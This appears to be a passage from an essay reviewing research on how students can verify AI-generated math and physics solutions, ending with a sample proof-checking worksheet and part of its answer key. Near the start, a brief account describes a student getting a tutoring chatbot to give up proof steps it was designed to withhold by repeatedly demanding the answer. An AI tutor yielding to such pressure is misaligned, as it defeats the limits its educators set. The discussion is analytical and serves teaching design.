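The comparison between the two tools is weaker evidence than this advice suggests. Students received both at once and chose which to use, and those with less confidence in their ability used both more. The same difficulties may have led some students both to use the chatbot and to do badly. The estimate for the feedback page is also imprecise. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis of the same course, found that each feedback request was associated with a gain of 0.068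 points (p = 0.31). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.07 points to a gain of about 0.20, so it includes losses per request larger than the 0.03 points estimated for each chatbot message.

The records do show how a student can get around a chatbot meant to withhold answers. In one conversation about divisibility, the chatbot asked guiding questions, and the student replied "I don't know, tell me" and later "Tell me the answer". Each time, the chatbot gave another step of the proof. Students can't make such requests on the feedback page, but they could still paste in a proof written by another chatbot. Any required attempt has this weakness when students work unsupervised.

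### When the attempt is wrong

Students who need help will often make mistakes in their own attempts. Suppose a student compares final answers and rejects the chatbot's whenever it differs. Let s be the chance that the student's answer is right, and w the chance that a wrong answer from the student matches a wrong answer from the chatbot. If the two succeed or fail independently, then

share of wrong AI answers rejected = 1 − (1 − s) × w

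share of correct AI answers rejected = 1 − s

With w at 30%, the student's own ability makes an enormous difference.

| Student's chance of being right | Wrong AI answers rejected | Correct AI answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 20% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 76% | 80% | −0.1 |

The weakest student catches three quarters of the chatbot's errors but discards an even larger share of its correct answers, so a mismatch between this student's answer and the chatbot's is no evidence that the chatbot is wrong.

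When a student and a chatbot make the same mistake, it is harder to notice because comparing their answers seems to confirm both. Shared mistakes are likely on puzzles like the bat and the ball, where nearly everyone is tempted to give the same wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when they matched the psychologists' own judgment. A student who independently makes the chatbot's mistake may therefore become more confident in the wrong answer than one who never attempted the problem.

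Attempting a problem first can make people anchor on their own answer instead of the AI's. When the two differ, it is sensible to recheck both, but people often keep their own. The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Some students in Zheng and colleagues' study also ignored correct advice and then answered wrongly.

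Courses can reduce this risk by asking students to explain why their solution and the AI's disagree instead of choosing between them. If both use the same method, the student can look for the first line where they differ and work out which version is right. A student who got stuck can submit the step where they stopped, which at least narrows "I don't understand the proof" to a question about one integral or inequality. But when the AI uses a different method, as it did for the trainee who balked at the vector approach, the student has no matching line to compare and has to judge the AI's argument by its own steps.

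## Requiring a check of every step

To judge an AI's argument by its own steps, a student needs a more specific task than "read it carefully". A course could require the student to write down four things for every line:

1. the claim that the line makes
2. the rule or theorem that allows it
3. whether the conditions of that rule hold
4. a test that could fail if the line were wrong

Naming the rule would have helped with the circular lattice proof, because the only rule that leads to its last line is the statement being proved. Writing down the conditions would have exposed the use of the extreme value theorem on an open interval.

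*Evaluating Large Language Models on Solved and Unsolved Problems in Graph Theory* (2026) similarly advises students to treat a model's output as a draft, check each logical step and assumption, and confirm that the conclusions follow from the definitions. This advice comes from examining a model's answers, not from a test of whether students who follow it catch more errors.

### An equation with one solution too many

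Suppose a student asks a chatbot to solve √(x + 7) = x − 5 and receives this invented solution:

1. √(x + 7) = x − 5
2. x + 7 = (x − 5)²
3. x + 7 = x² − 10x + 25
4. x² − 11x + 18 = 0
5. (x − 2)(x − 9) = 0
6. The solutions are x = 2 and x = 9.

The student's check might look like this.

| Line | Rule | Do the conditions hold? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Equal numbers have equal squares | Yes, but the step can't always be reversed | x = 2 fits line 2 (9 = 9) but not line 1 (3 = −3) |
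| 3 | Expand the square | Yes, for every x | At x = 1, the right side is 16 in both lines |
| 4 | Subtract x + 7 from both sides | Yes, for every x | At x = 1, the right side of line 3 minus the left is 8, and so is 1 − 11 + 18 |
| 5 | Factorize | Yes, for every x | At x = 0, the left side is 18 in both lines |
| 6 | A product is zero only if one of its factors is, and every earlier step can be reversed | No, because of line 2 | In line 1, x = 9 gives 4 = 4, but x = 2 gives 3 = −3 |

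Lines 2 to 5 are correct because any number that solves the original equation also satisfies each of them. The mistake is in line 6, which is valid only if the reasoning also works backwards. Two numbers with equal squares may be equal, or one may be the negative of the other. Squaring therefore adds the solutions of √(x + 7) = −(x − 5), including x = 2. The step from line 2 back to line 1 works only when x − 5 is at least zero, so the only solution is x = 9.

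To find the mistake, the student has to substitute x = 2 into the original equation. Substituting it into line 4 gives 4 − 22 + 18 = 0, which looks reassuring but cannot expose the mistake because line 4 comes after the squaring.

Substitution also can't reveal a missing solution. If a chatbot solves x² = 3x by dividing both sides by x, it gets x = 3, which satisfies the equation. The lost solution, x = 0, shows up only when the student checks the division step, which requires that x is not zero.

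### How small doubts add up

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some students to check every step of an AI's solution and compared them with students who did not have to. The closest, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), varied how solutions were displayed. Each of the 125 participants judged ten solutions to grade-school word problems and had to identify the faulty step in any that were wrong. The explanations, generated with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, contained nine kinds of planted errors, such as a missing step or a wrong unit conversion.

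| Format | Error detection rate | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 60 |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 60 |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 57.9 |

Dividing a solution into separate steps may therefore make errors easier to find without taking more time. But all three interactive formats also added a summary of the problem and gave each quantity its own color, so the steps may not account for all of the improvement. Participants never had to write down their reasons. Zhou and colleagues also drew on 450 wrong solutions and only 50 correct ones, so there is little evidence on how often people rejected correct solutions.

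False rejections could be a serious problem for a step check, because a long proof gives the student many chances to doubt a correct line. Suppose a student catches a wrong line half of the time and wrongly doubts 5% of correct lines. If the student rejects a proof whenever any line seems doubtful, and the judgments are independent, then for a proof of n lines

share of correct proofs rejected = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

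share of proofs with one wrong line rejected = 1 − 0.5 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

| Lines in the proof | Wrong proofs rejected | Correct proofs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 59% | 23% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 68% | 40% | 0.7 |
| 20 | 81% | 64% | 0.5 |

The student judges single lines equally well in every row, but gets worse at telling correct proofs from wrong ones as the proofs get longer. The student also rejects some of the wrong proofs because of a line that was correct. A student who can't find a reason for a line should therefore test it or ask about it, and reject the proof only if the line fails the test.

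### Fifteen questions in a physics lab

Borse and Bralin compared two ways of preparing students to critique an AI's solution. They studied 24 groups of three students from five lab sections of a large introductory physics course at Purdue University. In three sections, 15 groups spent about half an hour solving a textbook problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. In the other two sections, nine groups spent the same time critiquing an AI solution to that problem.

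The critiquing groups answered 15 questions based on the Minnesota Assessment of Problem Solving, a rubric for grading written physics solutions. Three questions covered each of the rubric's five categories: whether the solution describes the situation usefully, relies on suitable physics, applies it correctly to the problem, does the mathematics properly and proceeds logically. One question asked which part of the solution the students would verify before accepting it.

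All 24 groups then judged a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a harder problem, in which a small sphere rolls inside a spinning bowl. The solution had to plot the sphere's height over time. This required numerical integration, which calculates the motion in many small steps, but the model skipped the calculation and described only the general shape of the curve.

Many of the groups that had solved a problem gave the solution high marks, apparently because it looked polished and organized. Several others were skeptical of it because of their own misconceptions about physics. Some made well-founded criticisms, for example that it lacked diagrams or skipped steps.

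Several of the groups that had practiced critiquing noticed that the solution gave a rough sketch instead of the numerical calculation. Others pointed out that it didn't clearly define ψ, the symbol it used for the rolling angle, or that it was confusing about the limits of another angle. Experts who had graded the solution had also objected to the missing calculation and the unclear definitions.

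The comparison was small and qualitative. Borse and Bralin describe patterns in the groups' answers without counting how many groups made each criticism, and they assigned whole lab sections to each kind of preparation, so the sections may have differed from the start. The final task also used the same five categories as the 15 questions, so the critiquing groups had already practiced with the form. Some of them had said during the preparation that they would want to verify the plot, so they may have learned to look for that weakness rather than to judge solutions better in general. Because every group judged the same incomplete solution, the study can't show whether the questions would also lead students to reject good ones.

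Criteria can also lower students' opinion of AI output without making their judgments more accurate. In *Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (Sadidi and Prestel, 2024), 39 trainee physics teachers assessed ChatGPT-3.5's answers to teaching-related tasks against four set criteria. Their average rating of the answers' quality fell from 3.16 to 2.66 on a five-point scale. The study had no comparison group, so the trainees might have become more critical just by spending longer with the answers. Teaching plans also have no single correct version, so the lower rating could mean that the trainees saw real faults or that the exercise encouraged them to find some.

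### Explaining each line of a proof

Randomized experiments do support a related method called self-explanation, in which readers explain to themselves why each line of a text is true. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014), in *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, tested a short course in this method on mathematics students at Loughborough University in England. The students were told to identify the main idea in each line of a proof and explain it using earlier lines or their own knowledge. They then studied an example and practiced on another proof without feedback.

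In the first experiment, 38 students took the training, which lasted about 20 minutes, and 38 others read about the history of right-angled triangles. Both groups then studied a proof, commented aloud on each line, and took a comprehension test on it. The trained students scored 18.2 out of 28 on average, compared with 14.2 for the others, a difference of 0.95 standard deviations.

The trained students gave about twice as many real explanations (11.5 compared with 5.8). They also less often made remarks such as "OK, this makes sense", in which they expressed a feeling of understanding without giving a reason. Many of the students Selden and Selden interviewed had judged proofs by that feeling.

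A second experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 students who read silently. After the training, students moved their eyes between lines more often, as mathematicians do, although they did not spend significantly longer on the proof. They scored 7.6 out of 10 on the test, compared with 5.6 for the others.

The effect was smaller in ordinary lectures. About half of the 107 first-year students spent 15 minutes on a self-explanation booklet, and the rest spent 15 minutes on a time-management booklet. The self-explanation group did better on a proof they read immediately afterwards (by 0.41 standard deviations) and on a different proof 20 days later (by 0.35).

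These tests measured whether students understood valid proofs, not whether they caught errors in invalid ones. There is some reason to expect the training to help with both. The proof in the first experiment showed that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. It relies on every number with this remainder having a prime factor with the same remainder, which is true because the product of numbers that leave a remainder of 1 also leaves a remainder of 1.

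The flawed argument in Inglis and Alcock's study made the same claim about the remainder 1. A student who tried to give the same reason would find that it fails, because multiplying two numbers that leave a remainder of 3 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1, as in 3 × 3 = 9.

But self-explanation could also lead students to invent reasons why a false line is true. In the first experiment, trained students did not give significantly fewer false explanations than the others. The training also assumed that the proof was correct, whereas a student reading an AI's proof has to consider that a line may have no valid explanation. This is why the four-part check includes a test that the line could fail.

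Requiring written reasons might still help students who don't see checking as their job. Hodds and colleagues cite research by Weber in which students rarely spent more than two minutes judging an argument, and some were willing to accept one even after finding a logical flaw in it.

Having students write the reasons themselves may matter. Hodds and colleagues also describe an experiment with "e-Proofs", slides that explained a proof through highlighting, arrows and recorded commentary. Students who used them remembered less than students who spent the same time reading the plain proof. Displays that make errors easier to spot, like those Zhou and colleagues tested, may therefore not help students learn the mathematics.

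### Listing assumptions and answering subtasks

Two experiments with adults outside the classroom tested narrower versions of a step check. In the first, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarizing an article. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each task, and three of the five plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. Before giving their final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

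Participants who identified assumptions accepted flawed output less often than those who answered "what if" questions, although participants found the "what if" questions more helpful. Neither group's rate of over-reliance differed significantly from that of people with no extra questions.

The results are also hard to interpret because the analyses conflict. In the raw figures, the assumptions group judged the output most accurately, but in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that group was significantly less accurate than people given no questions. The model also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. Both reversals would make sense if the model had predicted mistakes instead of correct judgments. In that case, listing assumptions would have had a clear benefit, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report it that way.

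Another difference is that participants in the assumptions group could choose from suggestions that GPT-4o had written for each step, while the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. The suggestions may have drawn attention to the errors.

"What if" questions may work better in mathematics, where the answer is often definite. For example, replacing 3 with 4 in the converse argument about multiples of 3 shows that the same reasoning would also prove something false. By contrast, nobody can calculate how changing one step of a plan would affect an essay.

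*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested whether people do better when they answer parts of a question instead of seeing the AI's answer to the whole. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to graduate-level science, and were ones on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations. A third group received a list of subtasks and had to answer those on which the model had low confidence. The model then combined its own subtask answers with the participant's to produce a final answer.

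| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| With the AI's two likeliest answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| With subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the model's answers helped people significantly only when the model was right. When it was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Subtasks did not produce this pattern, and Xu and colleagues conclude that subtasks carry less risk of over-reliance.

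But the subtasks did not help people correct the model either. When the AI was wrong, the subtasks raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear whether participants saw the AI's proposed answers, because the paper states in one place that the list included them and in another that participants did not see them.

Anyone designing a step check can learn from the failures. For some logic puzzles, the model listed translating each clue as a subtask but left out solving the puzzle. In other questions, people had to decide whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. For one conversation about gardening, the model listed ten subtasks about gardening and none about the assistant's behavior.

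A student who checks only the steps a chatbot has written could miss a gap between them. The student also has to check whether any steps are missing and whether the last line answers the original question.

### Tests with numbers, extreme cases and second opinions

Some checks can expose an error that the student missed while reading. The simplest is to substitute a number for the variable. Suppose a chatbot expands (x − 5)² as x² − 25. At x = 1 the first expression is 16 and the second is −24, so the expansion is wrong. The two are equal only at x = 5, so a student who tries a random whole number from 1 to 100 has a 99% chance of catching the mistake.

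More generally, two different polynomials whose highest power is n can agree at no more than n values of x. A student who knows almost nothing about how the chatbot got its answer can therefore test an expansion with powers up to x⁴ at one number picked at random from the same 100, and the test will miss an error at most 4% of the time.

Trying numbers is less reliable for statements about all whole numbers. The expression n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A student who stopped after 20 cases would have good reason to believe a false claim. If the theorem is true but the proof is faulty, testing the theorem with numbers will not reveal the fault.

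Limiting cases, in which a quantity becomes very large or very small, are useful in physics because the answer is often already known. An incorrect formula can pass two such tests, as in the charged-rod problem, so it helps to try an ordinary value as well. No experiment seems to have measured how many of a chatbot's errors students catch with numerical tests or limiting cases.

Students can also check AI output against a second source. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that students in one course learned to compare a chatbot's output with their course materials and to try the same prompt in different tools. They also noticed that some models made more errors than others. The paper relies partly on students' self-ratings, so it doesn't show how many errors they caught.

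Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the same problems are hard for both. Suppose two models each get 90% of problems right, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer half of the time. If their failures are independent, 0.6% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If they fail on exactly the same problems, about 5% are wrong. Asking one model repeatedly can be even less informative. GPT-5.1, for example, picked the same wrong option in all 100 trials.

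A student can also ask a second model to look for mistakes in the first one's solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could identify the exact step where a solution went wrong, and found that they had difficulty even when given a correct solution for comparison. Today's models are probably better at this, but the student still has to decide which model is right. An objection is therefore most useful when it identifies a specific line that the student can test.

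### Lean and the risk of proving the wrong statement

Lean is a widely used proof assistant, a proof checker that also helps people write formal proofs. If Lean accepts a proof, its steps are almost certainly valid, so the student doesn't need to judge them.

The student does need to know what Lean has checked. Consider two statements about the equation at the start of this section:

- If √(x + 7) = x − 5, then x = 2 or x = 9.
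- √(x + 7) = x − 5 exactly when x = 2 or x = 9.

The first statement is true because the only solution is 9, and "x = 2 or x = 9" is true when x is 9, so Lean would accept a proof of it. The second statement is false, so Lean could not accept any proof of it. A student who saw that Lean had approved a proof ending in "x = 2 or x = 9" might easily conclude that both numbers were solutions.

Lean's conventions can cause the same problem. Its main mathematical library defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so in Lean √(x + 7) = 0 is true for every x ≤ −7. In a school course, it is true only for x = −7.

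A chatbot can introduce this kind of mismatch by itself. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2026) warns that a model may rewrite a problem in a form that is easier to prove without showing that the two forms are equivalent. Jones prefers models that display their reasoning, because the reasoning shows how they interpreted the question. Students who can read the formal statement can check for this by translating it back into ordinary language and comparing it with the assignment.

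There is little evidence on how Lean affects students' judgment of proofs. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (Gohr, Lawn and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Iannone and Thoma in which first-year students could choose to attend a Lean workshop. Of these, 99 completed a survey and 37 gave interviews. Some felt that Lean helped them understand what a rigorous proof requires, while others struggled with its syntax, found its proofs unnatural or lacked the time.

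A follow-up study found that students understood proof writing better, but it could not separate the effect of Lean from that of the extra practice. As Gohr and colleagues describe them, neither study tested whether students became better at catching a chatbot's errors.

Lean also requires more detail than professional mathematicians normally write, and its automatic commands can complete steps that a student could not do by hand. For some problems, such as real-world geometry questions, much of the work is turning the question into a formal statement.

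An AI model could do the translation, so students could keep writing proofs in ordinary language. Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) built *LeanTutor*, a system that translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time and stops at the first step Lean rejects. They tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on proofs about basic arithmetic that they had written themselves.

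Even with a correct reference proof to consult, the model faithfully translated only 57% of the steps in correct proofs. At that rate, it would faithfully translate a three-step proof about 18% of the time if the errors were independent. It actually translated 18% of whole correct proofs faithfully when it worked step by step, and 27% when it translated each proof all at once.

When Lean rejects a translated step, either the student's reasoning or the translation may be wrong. Lean may also accept a translation that means something different from what the student wrote. Current models would translate much better than earlier ones, but long proofs need very accurate translation. A system that translated 99% of steps correctly would still make at least one mistake in about 10% of ten-step proofs.

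Students may not think about errors even when software rejects them. *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025) studied students who used ChatGPT with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks whether a program does what its specification requires. Students who experimented with and modified ChatGPT's output made more progress than those who copied it and kept prompting for another version. The more successful students also tended to give ChatGPT all the relevant context and work on one part of the problem at a time. These are correlations, and stronger students may have worked this way because they already understood more.

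### Time and box-ticking

Checking every step at two minutes a line would take a student 20 minutes for a ten-line solution and an hour for a thirty-line proof. Few students would do this just to catch an occasional error, though the practice in reasoning may justify it in a course.

A teacher could limit the check to the lines most likely to contain a hidden mistake, such as those that apply a named theorem, divide by an unknown, take a root or square both sides. Words such as "clearly" and "thus" are also worth checking for, but a search for similar phrases missed half of Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's faulty proofs. Nobody seems to have tested how many errors a shorter check would miss.

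Students may also fill in the form without thinking through the step. "Rule: algebra. Conditions: yes. Test: passed" takes a few seconds to write, and a chatbot can produce a more convincing version just as quickly. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens.

A survey by Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics*, points to a similar problem. They asked students in a Boston University mechanics course in spring 2026 how they used and verified AI, and 105 of the 196 students consented to the use of their data. Students described solving the problem again themselves or tracing the AI's steps. But they earned a homework bonus point for completing the survey, which Geng and colleagues suspect encouraged some brief or formulaic answers. A step check that counts towards a grade gives students the same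 incentive.

An entry such as "at x = 2 the left side is 3 and the right side is −3" is harder to fake than "Conditions: yes" because it gives the teacher something to verify. A teacher could also pick one line at random and ask the student to explain it in person. This would take only a few minutes per student, and students who had copied their reasons from a chatbot would at least have to understand them.

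## Assignments in which checking the AI's solution is the task

A student who has to check an AI's solution before submitting it still has a reason to hurry, because the grade usually depends on the answer. A teacher can remove that reason by handing out finished solutions and grading how well students judge them.

Teachers had students check erroneous examples, which are worked solutions with planted mistakes, long before chatbots existed. According to *The effect of worked examples on student learning and error*, a theory by Ohlsson offers one reason this might help: explaining why a solution is wrong draws attention to the features of the problem that make it wrong.

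### What students learn from faulty worked examples

In 2007, Große and Renkl published an experiment in which students learned probability from worked examples. Some students saw only correct solutions, while others saw a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, with the errors either marked or left for them to find. Students who already knew the basics did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture. Students who knew little did better with correct solutions only, although marking the errors seemed to help them. In a follow-up, students thought aloud as they studied. Incorrect solutions led them to explain the errors but also to give fewer explanations based on the principles of probability.

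Other researchers found that incorrect examples helped weaker students too. Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) had 74 fourth and fifth graders study how to place decimals on a number line. Those who compared an incorrect example with a correct one learned more than those who compared two correct examples, whatever they knew beforehand. Booth and colleagues (2013) added examples to algebra tutoring software and asked students to explain them. Incorrect examples, alone or combined with correct ones, seemed especially useful for understanding concepts. Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that students with little prior knowledge gained the most.

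The difference may come from whether students had to find the error themselves. Booth and colleagues told students which examples were wrong, so students only had to explain the error. Some of Große and Renkl's students had to find the error first, which is hard for someone still learning the method. A course could therefore start each topic with marked errors and ask students to find unmarked ones only later.

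These experiments measured how well students learned the subject. They didn't measure whether students accepted fewer wrong solutions afterwards.

### AI solutions in proof courses

Since February 2023, students in proof courses at Arizona State University have criticized ChatGPT's proofs together in class. *ChatGPT and AI Enhancing Undergrad Math*, a classroom report by their teacher, Kawski, describes the method. Students were reluctant to point out mistakes in a classmate's proof, often because they didn't want to hurt anyone's feelings, but they didn't have this worry with ChatGPT, a "non-human peer".

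Kawski finds that ChatGPT makes many of the same mistakes as students, such as using a symbol without saying what it stands for, leaving out a case, or confusing a necessary condition with a sufficient one. One of the students Klawa and colleagues surveyed had the opposite impression. In one of Kawski's examples, from July 2025, ChatGPT "proved" that every continuous function extends continuously to the closure of its domain (the domain plus its boundary points). The function 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1 is a counterexample, because no value at 0 would make it continuous there. Kawski uses this false theorem to introduce uniform continuity and compactness, so students learn why those conditions matter by seeing a proof fail without them.

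A longer example is the problem of finding every n for which L-shaped tiles, each covering three squares, can tile an n × n board whichever single square is removed. Kawski guided GPT-4o towards the answer over two hours and 63 pages. On the 5 × 5 board, eight tiles have to cover 24 squares. Nine of the board's squares have odd row and column numbers, and a tile can cover at most one of them, so the tiling is impossible if the removed square is not one of those nine.

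ChatGPT eventually gave this argument, then added that if the missing square is colored, eight tiles can cover the eight remaining colored squares, "so coverage is possible". That doesn't follow, because the count only rules out some boards. Showing that the others can be tiled requires a tiling. The conclusion happens to be true, as it was in the circular lattice proof.

In an addendum, Kawski reports that GPT-5 quickly found a reasonably correct answer to the general problem but still failed to justify it. It drew a supposed tiling of the 5 × 5 board and wrote that anyone could check that each letter formed an L, but not every letter did. Kawski had already called the supply of useful AI errors "perhaps fleeting", and newer models have probably reduced it further. Kawski's report includes no measurements of what students learned.

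*The Ghost in the Theorem* describes a doctoral machine-learning course whose teacher included AI proofs in the homework. Publicly available models wrote proofs for a few selected problems with their reasoning mode on, and the teacher used their first responses unedited. Some proofs were correct. Others used a symbol without introducing it or skipped a crucial step, and students had to say exactly where the reasoning failed. If the proof was correct, they earned full credit for reading it.

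That rule makes accepting a proof much less work than rejecting one. If half the proofs are correct, a student who accepts them all unread earns half the credit. The post describes the outcomes as positive based on conversations with students, but gives no numbers.

The courses that Klawa and colleagues studied had a stricter rule. Students who used Copilot for homework had to evaluate its response and justify it using only results already covered, citing each by its number in the textbook or lecture notes. A student who has to look up a theorem's number will probably also see its conditions. However, in 8 of the 19 survey responses, students said they hadn't used AI for the coursework.

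### A calculus class in Portugal

The largest increase in correct solutions comes from a first-year course at Coimbra Business School in Portugal. In *From ChatGPT to classroom learning*, Borges, Caridade and colleagues (2026) followed 127 students working in 32 groups in the 2024–25 academic year. The topic was partial fractions, a method of integrating a complicated fraction by splitting it into simpler ones.

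The groups first tried to solve an integral with AI and other software, including ChatGPT and Wolfram Alpha, without help from the teacher. Only 15.6% produced a correct or mostly correct solution. Observers saw students scroll past the explanation to the final formula. One group said, "The steps make sense. Just write it down". Another got different results from two apps and said, "Both look logical, so we don't know which one to pick".

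The teacher then explained partial fractions and showed students how to check the AI's work by differentiating the answer, verifying the equations for the coefficients, breaking a long question to the AI into smaller ones, and comparing its output with that of a conventional mathematics program. Differentiation is especially useful because it reverses integration. Suppose a chatbot integrates 1/(x(x + 1)) and gets ln|x| + ln|x + 1|. The derivative is 1/x + 1/(x + 1), or (2x + 1)/(x(x + 1)), which is not the original function. The plus sign between the logarithms should be a minus.

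Afterwards, the groups solved the same integral again without AI, and 74.2% were correct or mostly correct. The median score rose from 40.5 to 90 out of 100, and 29 of the 32 groups improved. The 74.2% fits 23 of 31 groups, so one group may be missing from that figure. At least one group used the new check by differentiating its result, and looked for the mistake when it didn't get the original function back.

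Borges and colleagues can't separate the effect of the checks from that of the mathematics lesson. Students who learn partial fractions should get better at them even without being taught to check anything. The students in the study had also seen the same integral earlier that day, and no other class repeated it without the lesson or with a lesson that left out the checks. The score measured how well students solved the integral, not whether they rejected wrong AI solutions.

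In a final task, each group had a week to use AI to create and solve a new integral that met given conditions. Of the 32 groups, 24 submitted a suitable problem with a complete solution. Unlike the usual assignment, this one required students to know what a good problem looks like before they could judge the AI's attempt. But this task had no comparison group either.

### Choosing the solutions and the questions

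No published experiment seems to have compared designs for assignments in which students check an AI's solution. The reasons for choosing one design over another come mainly from how the scoring works and from research on related tasks.

Some of the solutions should be correct, so that students can't succeed just by rejecting everything. Steinbach and colleagues found no significant learning gain when half of the AI feedback contained errors. Their learners were trying to use the feedback and hadn't been asked to judge each piece, so this is weak evidence against mixing correct and incorrect solutions in a checking assignment.

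Students shouldn't know how many solutions on a sheet are wrong. If they know that exactly two out of four contain errors, a student who is sure about three can work out whether the last one is wrong without checking it. The number should also vary from sheet to sheet and sometimes be zero. On average, however, errors should be more common than in a good chatbot's work. If each solution had a 10% chance of being wrong, about two thirds of four-solution sheets would contain no errors, and students would get little practice in finding them. Teachers should explain that they have deliberately included extra errors, so that students don't conclude that chatbots are wrong half the time.

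Asking students only whether a proof is correct gives little evidence of understanding, because they can guess the answer or reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. Asking for the first faulty line prevents them from listing every line they dislike, and asking them to repair it shows whether they understand what the line was supposed to achieve.

Kawski's conversation with ChatGPT about tiles contains a good candidate for such an assignment. To get from an n × n board to one six squares wider, ChatGPT put the smaller board in the middle of the larger one. If the missing square was in the border, it proposed tiling the whole inner board. But a complete 7 × 7 board has 49 squares, which three-square tiles can't cover exactly. A student who objected only that "this step isn't rigorous" would miss this reason. A student who understands the difficulty could move the smaller board into whichever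 corner makes it include the missing square. This works for every n from 7 upwards, and the leftover strips, each six squares wide, can be tiled with 2 × 3 blocks.

Accepting a solution should take as much work as rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in companies' emissions reports. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong. Some also had to enter the correct value for each figure they flagged, and they accepted more wrong figures than participants who only had to flag them. If an assignment requires students to correct the solutions they reject but do nothing more for those they accept, it creates the same incentive to accept. Dropping the correction would remove that incentive, as would requiring an equally demanding explanation of why an accepted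 solution works.

The participants in that experiment were crowd workers copying numbers, and students have more reason to care about a correct repair. But Beck and colleagues found no consistent effect of a bonus for accuracy, and the small bonus in Li and colleagues' statistics study similarly led to few error reports. The version of *Bias in the Loop* published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* also reports no meaningful difference between starting with three correct AI figures and starting with three wrong ones. Opening a sheet with an obvious error may therefore not keep students alert for the rest of it.

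When current models make too few suitable errors, teachers can plant them by removing a necessary condition from a correct proof, replacing a theorem with its converse, or asking an older model to prove a false statement. The errors should resemble those that models still make. A wrong sign in the middle of a calculation is easy to insert but gives no practice in noticing a misapplied theorem. Teachers also need to check the solutions they present as correct and avoid proofs on which mathematicians would disagree. After students hand in their verdicts, they should learn which solutions were wrong and why.

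### A complete assignment

The following invented worksheet is for a first course in proof. Students complete it in class without devices. They already know that √2 is irrational, meaning it cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers.

*Instructions.* AI models wrote these solutions, and your teacher may have edited them. Any number of them may be wrong, including none. For each solution:

- (a) Accept or reject it.
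- (b) If you reject it, give the first faulty line and show why it fails. If you accept it, choose the line that most needs a reason and give the reason.
- (c) If you reject it, repair the proof. If the claim itself is false, give a counterexample and prove a corrected claim. If you accept it, change one number or condition so that the argument breaks, and say which line fails.

*Solution A.* If n is an odd positive whole number, then n² − 1 is a multiple of 8.

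1. Because n is odd, n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k.
2. So n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. One of k and k + 1 is even, so k(k + 1) is even.
4. Therefore 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8.

*Solution B.* The product of four consecutive positive whole numbers is a multiple of 24.

1. Among four consecutive numbers there is a multiple of 2, a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 4.
2. So the product is a multiple of 2, of 3 and of 4.
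3. Therefore it is a multiple of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.

*Solution C.* There are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational.

1. Let x = (√2)^√2.
2. If x is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2.
3. If x is irrational, take a = x and b = √2. Then a^b = (√2)^(√2 × √2) = (√2)² = 2.
4. One of these cases must hold, so such numbers exist.

*Solution D.* For every positive whole number n, 2ⁿ > n².

1. For n = 1, the claim is 2 > 1, which is true.
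2. Suppose 2ⁿ > n² for some n. Then 2ⁿ⁺¹ = 2 × 2ⁿ > 2n².
3. Also, 2n² ≥ (n + 1)².
4. So 2ⁿ⁺¹ > (n + 1)², and by induction the claim holds for every n.

The table gives one good answer to each question. Teachers should accept others.

| Solution | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | Line 3: k and k + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is even | With 16 in place of 8, line 4 fails (n = 3 gives 8) |
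| B | Reject | Line 3: 12 is a multiple of 2, 3 and 4 but not of 24 | Two of the numbers are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, so the product is a multiple of 8. It is also a multiple of 3, and 3 and 8 share no factor |
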